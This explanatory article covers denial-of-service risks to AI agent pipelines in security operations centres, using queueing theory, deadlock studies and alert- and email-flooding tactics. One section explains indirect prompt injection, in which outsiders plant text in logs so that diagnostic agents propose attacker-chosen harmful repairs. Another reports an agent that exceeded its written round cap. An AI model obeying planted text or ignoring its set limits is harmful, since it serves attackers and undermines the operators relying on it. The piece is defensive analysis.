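# Denial-of-service attacks on AI agent pipelines in security operations centres, and how to keep the pipelines running

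## How do AI agents handle security alerts, and where can they get stuck?

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unusable, usually by using up something it needs, such as network capacity or computing time. Some organisations now have AI agents investigate signs of a break-in, and an attacker can target those agents in the same way, by flooding them with work or by planting text that keeps them busy or makes them give up. These agents work in the security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. The SOC's job is to limit the damage from attacks that get past the preventive defences, according to *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An intruder who stalls the SOC therefore gains time inside the network.

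### From logs to agents

A SOC works from logs, the records that computers and programs keep of events such as logins, web requests and programs starting. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM (security information and event management) platform as one that collects these logs in one place and applies rules and filters to find unusual activity. When a rule matches, the SIEM produces an alert, a record that something may be an attack. People can also raise alerts, for example by reporting a suspicious email. Someone then has to triage the alert, which means deciding whether it is a real threat and how urgent it is.

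Most security alerts turn out to be harmless. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, cite surveys in which large SOCs receive more than 100,000 alerts a day and leave nearly 70 per cent without further investigation, though these figures are second-hand and SOCs differ widely. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of "alert fatigue", in which analysts facing a mass of false alarms miss real incidents or reach them late.

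An older way to automate alert handling is SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), software that runs a scripted "playbook" when a given kind of event occurs. A playbook might quarantine a laptop, block some network traffic and revoke a password. It takes the same steps every time, even when the event is harmless, so a badly configured playbook can cut off ordinary users.

An agent is a language model that chooses its next step, calls tools such as a log search, and reads the results until it decides it is finished. It differs from the "copilot" products that Roy and Singh describe, which offer suggestions while an analyst investigates. The important difference for availability is that nobody can count an agent's steps in advance, as an engineer can when writing a playbook, so nobody knows exactly how long the agent will take.

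### One login alert in Elastic's pipeline

In practice, SOCs combine all of these in a pipeline, the series of steps that takes an alert from arrival to verdict and response. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, has published a detailed account of the pipeline its own security team runs. Suppose an alert comes in about an employee's account logging in to the company's Amazon cloud (AWS) from an unfamiliar IP address.

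An ordinary scripted workflow handles the alert first, without AI. It runs up to 16 fixed database queries to find out whether the address belongs to known company infrastructure. One of them looks for a low-risk login from the same address within the past 24 hours at Okta, the company's sign-in service. If any query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert immediately. Elastic's principle is never to send a model a question that a query can answer, because the query is faster and uses no tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and bill a model's text). Because one match is enough, the workflow could also close an alert caused by an intruder working through an employee's own connection.

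If nothing matches, the workflow gathers background from more than 20 sources, including the employee's role and location, the past week's logins, and other alerts about the same person or address in the past 72 hours. It puts all this into a single note for an Initial Triage agent, which must open its reply with a line in a fixed format stating a verdict, an assessment and a level of confidence. The workflow searches the reply for that line. It closes the alert if the line reports a false positive with high confidence, and otherwise sends the alert onward.

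The workflow then opens a case, a shared file for all findings about the alert, and runs specialised agents based on where the alert came from. An AWS alert triggers the AWS agent and a cloud forensics agent, but not the agents for Windows and Mac computers. Each agent adds its findings to the case as a comment. Elastic has the agents report only facts so that one agent's interpretation does not bias the final decision.

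A Final Review agent makes that decision. It reads the case and can check it against Elastic's library of threat research, but it cannot search the logs further. It then writes a verdict, a timeline and a list of recommended actions. If it is confident that the login was harmless, the workflow closes the case. If it is confident that the login was an attack, the workflow can raise the severity and message the analysts.

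Elastic says the whole process takes under 3 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for an analyst working by hand. The same account says the finished case is typically ready within a minute of the alert. The company's figures are not quite consistent, and they describe typical alerts, whereas a denial-of-service attack relies on unusual ones.

### The agent loop and its waits

Each agent repeats the same cycle. As Anthropic describes it for its own agent software, the model evaluates its input and requests one or more tools, the software runs them and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The model's output therefore normally determines when a run ends. A simple question may take two or three turns and a complex task dozens of tool calls. OpenAI, writing about its coding agent Codex, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls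 for a single request and exhaust its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call.

A research prototype from the University of Oslo limits the loop more tightly, to two passes. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) tests a design in which one model call picks the log queries, another summarises the results and a third returns one of four outcomes: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. Only the last outcome starts another pass. The researchers note that allowing more than two passes would require a proper termination condition for the loop.

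At nearly every turn of the loop the agent is waiting for something outside itself. In the login case the waits look like this:

| The agent waits on | In the login case | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | A search of the account's recent activity | The search returns or fails |
| A model | Every reasoning step, and the final report | The model service completes its reply |
| A quota (a ceiling on calls or tokens in a given period) | Any call after the allowance has run out | The allowance refills, or someone raises it |
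| Another agent | Final Review, which needs the AWS findings in the case | The AWS agent posts its comment |
| A person | Approval to disable the account | An analyst answers |

Some designs have more of these waits than others. In a second pipeline that Elastic has described, three agents run in sequence, each starting only when the one before it has finished. One looks for patterns in past cases, one investigates and one writes the summary. Waits for a person are often deliberate. Roy and Singh send any response with a high projected impact on the business to an analyst and let lower-risk responses run automatically. This is sensible, but it means that the most serious cases have to wait for analysts, who are the scarcest resource.

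The waits also tend to lengthen as a case goes on, because each model call carries the whole conversation so far. Elastic measured an average of roughly 10,000 input tokens per call for its narrow agents and 36,000 for broader ones. In *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, Jewitt compared the two kinds by giving the same four Mac alerts to a specialised agent with its method written out in full and to a general agent that looked up its methods as it went. The specialised agent averaged 4 model calls and 41 seconds. The general one averaged 12 calls and 148 seconds, spent more than half of its calls deliberating without gathering new evidence, and took a different path on each run. Four alerts is a tiny sample, as Jewitt says, so the exact ratio is not reliable. But both agents handled the same alerts, so the extra time came from the way the general agent worked.

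### Why agents read what attackers write

If an agent's own choices determine how long it runs, anything that influences those choices can also affect its running time. Much of what a SOC agent reads comes from the attacker, and this is hard to avoid. To judge a phishing email, the agent has to read its body. To judge a suspicious program, it reads the file's name, the command that launched it and perhaps the code. Even a login alert can include text from the attacker, since a log of failed logins typically records the username that the attacker typed.

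Attackers can plant text in material an agent reads, such as a log or an email, to change what the agent does. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text and has no sure way to tell them apart.

Outsiders can easily plant text in an email, and they can also get text into logs without being able to write to them directly. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, demonstrated this on agents that diagnose faults in IT systems, which is closely related to SOC work. Their attack tool, AIOpsDoom, sends a public-facing application requests that are bound to fail. Applications often include parts of a failed request when they log the error, so the outsider's text ends up in the telemetry, the logs and measurements that the agent reads. The burst of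 errors can also set off the alert that activates the agent.

The researchers ran 180 trials, covering three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful "repairs" recommended by the planted text. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90 per cent of the trials. The planted text worked by resembling a plausible diagnosis. The researchers then replaced this text with standard injection phrases from public sources, using the set-up that was easiest for the attacker. None of the phrases worked, and the agent recognised the telemetry as malicious in about half of those runs.

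The 90 per cent figure probably does not carry over to a SOC in late 2026. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old, and the newer GPT-4.1 was already somewhat harder to fool. The finding about access holds up better because it does not depend on the model. On one application, 120 requests left 29 telemetry records containing the outsider's text. The study also measured bad repairs and counted a stalled agent as a failed attack. In 3.6 per cent of the runs with standard phrases, the agent used up its 35 rounds without giving an answer. That would suit an attacker who wanted to cause delay, although with so few runs it may have been chance.

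Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which replaces values that outsiders control with neutral labels before the agent sees them. It suits fault diagnosis, where what a user typed seldom matters. It works less well for a SOC agent, because a strange command or file name is often the evidence, and masking it would leave the agent little to investigate.

Taking tools away from an agent also helps, because the agent then cannot run a harmful query or search endlessly. Elastic gives its pattern-finding agent no tools and says that injected content therefore cannot override the agent's behaviour, but this claim is too strong. Planted text can still influence what the agent writes, and in Elastic's design that output goes straight to an investigating agent that does have tools.

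### Four forms of lock-up

Overload, bad luck and planted text can all cause lock-up, a state in which alerts keep arriving but the pipeline does not produce verdicts in time to be useful and does not recover without help. Lock-up takes four forms, which look quite different to an analyst.

A slow pipeline still produces verdicts, only late. At the speeds in Jewitt's comparison, a single worker (a slot that runs one investigation at a time) would finish about 88 alerts an hour with the specialised agent and 24 with the general one. Slowness alone is a nuisance, but it becomes lock-up once alerts arrive faster than the workers can clear them and the backlog keeps growing. Operators can watch for this by tracking the age of the oldest alert without a verdict.

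A pipeline is stuck when it has halted at one of the waits in the table and nothing will end that wait. For example, a log search may never return, or an approval request may have gone to someone who has gone home. The cases then stay open while the model is nearly idle. Vinay (2025), a Microsoft security researcher, notes in the survey *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* that when agents depend on outside tools, a single service going down can break the whole chain of reasoning.

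A looping pipeline keeps calling the model. Elastic found this in one of its own forensic agents, whose instructions set a "hard cap" of 12 rounds. The agent regularly made 14 to 19 model calls because at the end of each one it found another thing to check, and each check was defensible on its own. The model treated the written cap as just more text to weigh. Elastic replaced it with a short ordered list of steps ending in an instruction to give a verdict, and the count fell to between 7 and 9. That agent did finish, but teams of agents can fail to. Vinay describes loops in which they keep asking one another for clarification or a new plan and never converge. The sign of a loop is a rising number of model calls per case with no rise in verdicts.

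The last form is the hardest to see because the pipeline still runs at full speed, but some alerts never get a verdict or are never properly examined. The cause can be mundane. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers (the machines that manage user accounts), so it cannot see what happens on the other two. In Elastic's pipeline, a detection rule that lacks the right tag skips some of the checks. An agent's run can also end without a verdict, and the alert then goes unnoticed unless the workflow treats a missing verdict as a failure. Every speed figure stays healthy throughout, and may even improve, because the pipeline has less to do. To catch logging failures, *To SOC or not to SOC?*, an article by NCSC security architect David S, proposes feeding a known marker into the system at intervals and raising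 an alarm if it doesn't appear in the logs within a set time.

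## Why can one stuck step stop the whole pipeline?

A pipeline can run only a fixed number of investigations at once, so an alert that occupies a worker for a long time leaves fewer workers for other alerts. The harm depends mainly on how busy the workers already were, and basic queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) can quantify it.

Cases can get stuck even when nobody is attacking. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a tool that scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops without a reliable limit and reported 74 potential ones, or roughly one for every 90 projects. In a typical case, an error or a failed check sends the program back to the same model call, with no limit on the number of repeats. The number of findings is small, but the tool looked for missing limits, and an agent can also hold a worker for a long time when its limit is set too high.

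### Little's law and utilisation

The basic result is Little's law, which relates three averages:

L = λ × W

Here L is the number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the rate at which they arrive, and W is the time each one spends there. In *Telling Stories About Little's Law* (2018), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applies the law to computer systems, where L is the number of requests in progress at once. The law holds no matter how irregularly items arrive or in what order the system serves them, as long as arrivals and departures balance in the long run. John Little published a proof in 1961. His later paper, *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, shows that the law is also exact over a finite period, such as a day, that begins and ends with the system empty.

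A SOC that has no good record of how long its investigations take can estimate the average by dividing the average number of open cases by the number of verdicts the pipeline produces per hour. If 60 cases are open on average and the pipeline produces 400 verdicts an hour, the average case takes 60/400 of an hour, or 9 minutes.

Suppose a pipeline with ten workers receives 400 alerts an hour, and each alert occupies one worker for 60 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but ten workers is realistic. Elastic's scaling guide, *Kibana task manager*, gives ten as the default number of background tasks that one instance of Kibana, the company's alerting and reporting server, can run at a time. Each worker can finish 60 alerts an hour, so the pipeline has a capacity of 600 an hour. By Little's law, the average number of busy workers is 400 × 1/60, or about 6.7. The pipeline's utilisation, the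 share of its capacity in use, is therefore 67 per cent.

A worker is busy for as long as it holds a case, even if it is only waiting for a log search to return. So capacity depends on how long cases last, and very little on how much computing they need. The Kibana guide gives a maximum of 1,200 tasks a minute for one instance with ten slots, assuming each task takes less than half a second. If every task took a minute, the same instance would complete only 10 a minute.

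### Why waits rise so steeply

At 67 per cent utilisation, alerts sometimes have to wait even though the pipeline has plenty of spare capacity, because they arrive in bunches and some take longer to process than others. A worker that was idle at 10:00 has no extra capacity for a burst at 10:05. As utilisation rises, workers have less spare time to clear one burst before the next arrives, and unprocessed alerts accumulate.

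In the simplest case, where a single worker handles alerts that arrive at random and take randomly varying times to process, the average number of alerts in the system is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ (rho) is the utilisation. *Latency Sneaks Up On You* (Brooker, 2021) uses this formula to show how misleading a nearly full system can be. The average is 1 at 50 per cent utilisation, 9 at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. Near full utilisation, halving the spare capacity, 1 − ρ, roughly doubles the average.

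Ten workers that share one queue do better than this, because a waiting alert can go to whichever worker becomes free first. The standard formula for a shared queue gives these waits for the example, if arrivals are random and durations vary randomly around 60 seconds:

| Alerts an hour | Utilisation | Average wait for a worker |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 67% | 3 seconds |
| 480 | 80% | 12 seconds |
| 540 | 90% | 40 seconds |
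| 570 | 95% | 1 minute 39 seconds |
| 594 | 99% | 9 minutes 38 seconds |
| 600 or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing |

An increase from 400 to 540 alerts an hour adds 37 seconds to the average wait, which few analysts would notice. A further 54 alerts an hour adds another 9 minutes. Brooker suggests watching the slowest few per cent of requests, because their delays grow early and give warning of an overload.

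Elastic recommends keeping at least 20 per cent more capacity than the expected workload needs, because an active alert can set off a burst of extra tasks. In the table, that would put the pipeline at about 83 per cent utilisation, with an average wait of around 18 seconds. This margin is reasonable for ordinary bursts but much less adequate when some cases are long.

### What a long case costs

A case that runs for 20 minutes uses as much worker time as 20 ordinary alerts. The ten workers have 600 worker-minutes each hour, and ordinary alerts use 400. Ten 20-minute cases an hour would use the remaining 200 and bring utilisation to 100 per cent. They would also be hard to spot in a count of alerts, which would rise only from 400 to 410. A 20 per cent margin over the normal load is 80 worker-minutes, enough for 80 extra ordinary alerts but only four 20-minute cases.

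Thirty such cases an hour need 600 worker-minutes, which is the pipeline's full capacity. If the pipeline handles the most urgent alerts first and the long cases look urgent, they can occupy all ten workers, and ordinary alerts then get no verdicts. If it handles alerts in order of arrival, it gets through about 60 per cent of each kind, because total demand is 1,000 worker-minutes an hour against a capacity of 600. About 160 ordinary alerts then join the backlog every hour.

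The backlog also outlasts its cause. After one hour of this, the queue holds 400 worker-minutes of unfinished work. Even if the long cases then stop arriving, the pipeline has only 200 spare worker-minutes an hour, so it needs another two hours to catch up, and new alerts still have to wait during that time. Retries can prolong the delay by adding load when the pipeline is already behind.

Long cases do more damage than their share of the work suggests. For a single worker that takes alerts in order of arrival, Felix Pollaczek published the relevant formula in 1930:

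average wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

E[S²] is the average of the squared durations, so a 20-minute case counts 400 times as much as a 1-minute case. About 20 times as many alerts arrive while the long case is running, and each waits about 20 times as long for it to finish. Suppose one worker receives 40 alerts an hour and takes exactly a minute over each. The average wait is 1 minute. Ten more such alerts an hour would raise it to 2.5 minutes. Adding one 20-minute case every two hours instead would create the same amount of extra work but raise the average wait to 12 minutes. The effect is weaker with ten workers, because nine can continue while one handles the long case.

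A case that never ends removes a worker. With three workers gone, the example pipeline can handle 420 alerts an hour. It still keeps up with the 400 that arrive, but the average wait rises from 3 seconds to about two and a half minutes. Losing a fourth worker cuts capacity to 360 alerts an hour, so the backlog grows without limit even though six workers are still running normally. With one stuck case a day, the pipeline would reach that point in four days if nobody noticed.

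To an analyst, all of these problems look at first like late verdicts. Elastic's troubleshooting guide for late tasks lists a pool that is too small for its workload and tasks that run too long as separate possible causes. It helps to distinguish them early, because adding workers solves the first problem but only postpones the second if the stuck cases never end.

### Steps in series and in parallel

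We have treated each case as a single block of time so far, but a real case has several steps and must finish all of them. If a case has five steps in a row and each finishes 99 per cent of the time, all five finish about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵). At 400 alerts an hour, about 20 cases an hour would get stuck. If nothing released them, they would occupy all ten workers in about half an hour. Even if a rule ended every stuck case after 20 minutes, the stuck cases would use nearly 400 worker-minutes an hour and push the pipeline over its capacity.

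So 99 per cent reliability is poor for a single step. At 99.9 per cent per step, about two cases an hour would get stuck, and the ten workers would last about five hours. Multiplying the steps' reliabilities assumes that they fail independently. If all five steps depend on the same log store, they will tend to fail together, and the pipeline may run perfectly for a month and then lose every case at once.

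Running steps in parallel saves time, but a step that combines their results, such as Elastic's Final Review, has to wait for the slowest. If each specialised agent finishes within a minute in 90 per cent of cases, two independent agents both finish within a minute in 81 per cent, and three in 73 per cent. Each added agent therefore makes the typical case a little slower and a very slow case more likely. If one agent hangs, the others' work sits unused in the case file.

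### Shared services, locks and quotas

Separate workers do not help much if they all depend on one service. Head-of-line blocking occurs when a slow item at the front of a queue or shared service delays everything behind it. The term comes from networking, where a data packet waiting for a busy exit can hold up the packets behind it even though their own exits are free. In a SOC, the shared service might be a log search, a malware-analysis tool or a program that checks whether an agent's next action is safe. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four workers that shared one checking service. When one worker held the service for over 12 minutes, the others waited 113 to 146 seconds and throughput fell by 23.3 per cent.

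Security products sometimes create this kind of queue on purpose with a lock, a marker that only one task can hold at a time, to keep two tasks from changing the same thing at once. According to Splunk's *Phantom app metadata*, the 2020 developer documentation for its playbook software, actions that share a lock run one at a time even when they belong to different apps. If a developer does not choose a lock, the software uses one for the system the action works on, so every search of the same log server goes through a single queue.

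In a post on Splunk's user forum, *When running a Splunk action why the error "Failed to acquire lock"?*, apollo_sj described a playbook that ran a search for every incoming event. Sometimes the search tried for about 30 minutes to get its lock and then failed. Another user replied that the same error had led them to a search that had been running for 24 hours. These are only anecdotes, and the software has changed since the 2020 documentation. Splunk's cloud version now ends an action if its app doesn't show progress at least every five minutes. That should catch a search that has hung, but a very slow one can keep reporting progress and continue running.

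Unrelated actions can also delay each other when they share an overall limit. Splunk's on-premises version runs at most 150 actions at a time across all connected systems by default, according to Splunk's *Set the global action concurrency limit*. If each action takes 30 seconds, 150 slots can complete 300 actions a minute. If one connected system slows down so much that its actions take 10 minutes, and those actions fill every slot, only 15 actions finish each minute. An urgent request to disable an account would then have to wait for a slot, even if the account management system was working perfectly.

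The quota on a language model is another limit of this kind, and long cases use it up especially fast. At the rates Elastic measured for its own agents, a narrow agent uses roughly 40,000 tokens on an ordinary alert. A broader agent that ran for 20 minutes would make nearly 100 calls and use about 3.5 million tokens, enough for almost 90 ordinary alerts. This comparison is only a rough guide because the figures come from different measurements.

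In the ten-worker example, ordinary alerts would use 16 million tokens an hour at this rate. Suppose the SOC's quota is 24 million, so that ordinary alerts use 67 per cent of it, the same share as of the workers' time. Ten 20-minute cases an hour would use up the spare worker time, but the third would exhaust the quota. Every worker, including those on easy alerts, would then stop at its next model call, as would any other program that shares the quota. The pipeline would look fully busy because each stopped worker would still hold a case.

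Adding workers does not fix a shared bottleneck, and it can make things worse by lengthening the queue for the shared service. Elastic ran into this kind of limit in Kibana. Before it redesigned parts of the task manager, throughput in its own tests improved little beyond 16 servers and 3,200 tasks a minute, partly because the servers were competing for the same resources.

### An alert that crashes every worker

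An alert can also crash one worker after another. If it contains a malformed file that crashes the program reading it, the worker never finishes. The queue then reassigns the alert to another worker, as designed, and that worker crashes too. Without a limit on attempts, a single alert can bring down all ten workers in turn, then start again as they recover. If several investigations share a program, each crash interrupts all of them.

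Retrying a failed alert can block the pipeline, but it also rescues alerts whose workers failed for unrelated reasons. Systems therefore usually count attempts and stop after a set limit. Elastic's *Task Manager settings in Kibana* gives a default of three, after which Kibana abandons the task as failed. The queue has to record each attempt before it begins, because a crashed worker cannot report its own failure. An abandoned alert still needs a verdict, so many systems move it to a separate dead-letter queue.

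### Deadlock

A deadlock can occur even when every part is working correctly, unlike the cases above, where something outside the queue is slow or broken. Two or more tasks each hold something that another needs, and none can proceed until another releases what it holds. For example, one agent might lock a case file and wait for the tool that isolates computers, while a second agent has reserved that tool and is waiting for the case file.

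A single playbook can deadlock with itself. D3 Security's *Mutex Lock and Unlock Tasks* (2024), a manual for another playbook product, warns against placing two steps that take the same lock one after the other. The first step keeps the lock until everything after it has finished, including the second step, which cannot start without the lock. The playbook waits indefinitely, and according to the manual, the product's timeout setting does not resolve the problem. Palo Alto Networks' *Demisto Lock* describes a lock whose timeout applies to the waiting task, which stops waiting if the lock has not become free. That would turn a permanent wait into an ordinary failure that the pipeline can detect.

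Software can find deadlocks by tracking which agents are waiting for which others. *SyncPlan* (2026), which coordinates teams of game-playing agents, draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. If the arrows form a closed loop, no agent in the loop can move. The system checks for loops at every frame of the game and requests a new plan from the coordinator when it finds one. This works because every wait is an explicit instruction that the software can read. It would miss two agents that keep asking each other for more information in ordinary text, and it would not help an agent waiting for a failed log server, since that wait is not part of a loop.

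Language models deadlock in simple tests. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used a classic puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. With five copies of the same model acting simultaneously, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 per cent. Players that chose at random deadlocked in only 13 per cent. Random play can do better because identical models with identical instructions tend to make the same move at the same moment. With only 20 or 30 runs per model, the results cannot rank the models, and GPT-5.2 was not clearly worse than chance.

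The rules around the models strongly affected whether they deadlocked. Hasan and BusiReddyGari told Gemini 2.5 Flash that even-numbered philosophers should reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, and it did not deadlock in any of 20 runs. Three rounds of discussion before each move had the same effect but required four to five times as many model calls, and a single round hardly helped. Zero failures in 20 runs is still compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16 per cent. A SOC can get a stronger guarantee by having ordinary software hand out the locks in a fixed order, so that preventing deadlock doesn't depend on a model following the rule.

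Newer models still deadlock. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), by the same researchers, had five philosophers take turns in a shuffled order. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10 per cent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 53 per cent. The rules differed from those of the earlier test, so comparing the two sets of figures does not show whether models are improving, and companies have released stronger models since. The small model Mistral-Small 24B avoided deadlock in 83 per cent of its runs, but none of its philosophers ever ate. A SOC that monitors only for deadlocks could similarly miss a pipeline that keeps running without producing verdicts, and would do better to count verdicts.

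It is hard to say how often this would happen in a real SOC, where agents seldom compete for resources so symmetrically. The design of the pipeline probably matters more than the choice of model. If cases move in one direction only, as they do from Elastic's specialised agents to its Final Review agent, an earlier agent never waits for a later one, so the agents cannot all end up waiting for each other. Deadlock is possible again when a reviewer can send questions back and wait for the answers, or when several agents need the same pair of locks.

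## How can an attacker overload the pipeline with too many alerts?

An attacker can overload a pipeline by causing more alerts than its workers can process, without using planted text or malformed files. An agent could deal with any one of these alerts in about a minute. A flood of alerts is hard to filter because each one looks ordinary, and it is easy to start because outsiders can set off many kinds of alert. For example, an attacker can repeatedly fail to log in, scan a company's servers, or send suspicious emails for its staff to report.

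### Flooding intrusion detectors in 2001

Attackers could flood security teams with false alarms long before language models existed. Around 2000, many organisations used intrusion detection systems, which compared network traffic with signatures (patterns typical of known attacks) and raised an alarm at each match. Giovanni's *Fun with Packets* described a tool called Stick that generated traffic to match the public signatures of Snort, a popular free detector. Stick set off more than 450 alarms in two seconds and drove the detector's processor to full load. Giovanni's real target was the staff, because organisations hire just enough people to handle a normal number of alarms, and those people have no hope of finding one real attack in a list of 60,000.

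Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, independently built a similar tool and kept it private. They expected competent administrators to recognise a flood as obvious as Stick's, and worried more about quieter uses of false alarms. An attacker could mix a real attack into a stream of false alarms, or set off the same false alarm repeatedly until staff learned to ignore it, then launch a real attack that triggers the same alarm. Repeated false alarms could also mislead an agent that looks for patterns in past cases, as one of Elastic's does, if those cases all ended as false positives.

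The 2001 tools exploited a weakness that developers could fix. Many detectors judged each packet of data on its own, so they raised alarms about packets that belonged to no real connection. A detector that checked for a connection first could ignore those packets. No such check helps against a flood of failed logins or phishing emails, because those events actually happened.

### Informational denial of service

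*Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who feed an AI system material that increases its detections, so that analysts waste time correcting them. The entry also covers attackers who make AI agents produce large numbers of minor events or actions that need human review. A SOC that adopts agents therefore has another queue that attackers can flood, the queue of agсents' requests for human review.

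Huang and Zhu (2021) named the general tactic in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*. An informational denial-of-service attack exhausts the attention of the people monitoring a system, rather than the system's computing resources. The attacker launches many feints, which are easy attacks meant only to trigger alerts, and hides a real attack among them. In one of their examples, an intruder at a nuclear power plant keeps trying to open a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the reactor's temperature. The operators are so busy with the login alerts that they respond too late to the temperature sensors.

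In a mathematical model by Huang and Zhu, operators who try to look at every alert do worse than those who inspect fewer alerts properly, because rushed inspections often give the wrong answer. In a follow-up paper, *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) used machine learning to choose which alerts to make less noticeable, which cut the risk by up to 20 per cent in simulations. They did not observe a real attack in either paper. In the simulations, the most destructive floods took more resources than they were worth to the attacker, but this is less reassuring when the feints are emails, which take few resources to send.

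A March 2026 article in The Hacker News applied the idea to phishing. An attacker sends thousands of crude phishing emails to a large company, mixed with a few carefully written ones for people with access to important systems. Employees report the crude emails. As the queue grows, analysts spend less time on each report and dismiss anything that resembles earlier harmless ones. Good staff training makes this worse because better-trained employees report more emails.

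According to the article, red-team exercises (authorised mock attacks) and incident reports have documented such campaigns, but it names none of them. Conifers.ai, which wrote the article, sells an AI system for investigating phishing reports. The article also claims that AI agents would give every report the same scrutiny however long the queue. Although agents don't get tired, a long queue can still use up their workers and quota.

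### Email bombing

The evidence is much better for a related tactic, email bombing, in which criminals flood one person's inbox with thousands of messages. They usually sign the victim up to newsletters and online accounts, so that the messages come from legitimate senders. *Subscription Bombing* (Payer and Wüest, 2026) analysed 24 waves, totalling 46,970 emails, that hit European companies in late 2024. An average wave delivered 1,957 emails, at 1,516 an hour, to people who normally received fewer than ten an hour. In a case study of two victims, Microsoft's spam score rated more than 70 per cent of the emails as not spam. Half of the attacks came on a Friday, when a security team may be about to go home. The sample is small and the data came from xorlab, the email security company where Wüest works, but the figures are simple counts of real emails.

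Attackers sometimes flood an inbox with emails to hide a message. In a 2024 case that Payer and Wüest cite, the victim found a confirmation for a fraudulent iPhone purchase among the unwanted emails. More often in recent reports, the flood is a pretext for a phone call or chat message. The attacker pretends to be from the company's IT department, offers to fix the problem and asks for remote access to the computer. Leaked chat logs of the ransomware group Black Basta describe this plan.

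Several security companies have seen it in practice:

- Geronikolou and Traill (2025), in *Email bombing exposed*, describe an attack on a customer of Darktrace, their employer. One user received more than 150 emails from 107 domains in under five minutes, and all of them passed the customer's email filter. After a fake IT call, the user's computer began scanning the network. Darktrace's software proposed blocking the scan, but the customer had set it to wait for human approval, so the scan went on until the security team stepped in.
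- Google's threat researchers traced a campaign that began in December 2025 to a group they call UNC6692. After the flood, the group sent victims to a fake "Mailbox Repair Utility" that stole their passwords, as Help Net Security's *Attackers use MS Teams, fake mailbox repair utility to breach organizations* (2026) reports.
- In October 2026 the security company Arctic Wolf reported more than 400 incidents of fake IT support on Microsoft Teams. A "significant number" began with an email flood, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Exploit Teams External Chat to Breach Organizations* (2026). Once a victim responded, malicious code could be running in less than 15 minutes.

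These cases show that criminals routinely flood their victims, but each flood was meant to confuse an employee, so the cases do not show criminals deliberately overloading a SOC. The claim that some phishing campaigns are designed to exhaust analysts is plausible, since attackers have the tools and the motive, but it seems to be based on vendors' statements.

Email bombing can still affect a SOC as a side effect, because victims may report hundreds of the emails and a detection rule may raise alerts about them. MITRE's *Email Bombing* (2025), an entry in its catalogue of conventional attacks, also warns that a flood of emails can bury security alerts and help-desk tickets. If a pipeline asks for approval by email, flooding one analyst's inbox could therefore stall urgent cases while the pipeline works normally.

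### What 2,000 extra reports do to ten workers

The ten-worker pipeline from earlier receives 400 alerts an hour and can process 600. If employees submit an extra 2,000 phishing reports, spread evenly over one hour, 2,400 alerts arrive and the workers finish 600, which leaves a backlog of 1,800. If the pipeline handles alerts in order of arrival, a real alert that arrives at the end of that hour waits three hours while the workers clear the backlog.

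Once the flood ends, the pipeline can process only 200 alerts an hour beyond the ordinary 400, so clearing the backlog takes nine hours.

| Time since the flood began | Backlog | Wait for a new alert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 150 | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 900 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 1 hour (flood ends) | 1,800 | 3 hours |
| 4 hours | 1,200 | 2 hours |
| 7 hours | 600 | 1 hour |
| 10 hours | 0 | Back to normal |

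Over the ten hours, about 4,000 ordinary alerts wait an average of an hour and a half each. An alert that arrives only five minutes into the flood waits 15 minutes. In Arctic Wolf's cases, that was enough time for the attackers to get from a victim's first reply to running their code.

The attacker's costs are tiny in comparison. One service that Payer and Wüest examined charged as little as $1 per 1,000 emails. Many recipients will ignore or delete the emails, but even if only one in ten led to a report, the attacker could cause 2,000 reports by sending 20,000 emails for about $20.

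Adding workers helps a great deal. With 20 workers, the same flood would leave a backlog of 1,200 alerts and a wait of one hour, and the pipeline would catch up in an hour and a half. But the attacker can double the flood for a few more dollars. It usually makes more sense to reduce the work, for instance by treating 2,000 reports of the same email as one case, or to handle urgent alerts first.

An attacker can also flood a pipeline slowly, without a dramatic spike in any single hour. An extra 250 alerts an hour is 50 more than the example pipeline can absorb, so after a day the backlog is 1,200 alerts and a new alert waits two hours.

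### The limits that vendors publish

Many SOCs buy their agents as a service, in which case the vendor's limits may matter more than the number of workers. Google's alert triage agent takes 60 seconds per investigation on average and 20 minutes at most, according to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* (as of November 2026). It has no investigation queue and does not automatically analyse alerts that arrive beyond its limit. By default, it investigates every alert from a long list of supported log sources, so trivial alerts use the same allowance as serious ones unless the customer changes that setting.

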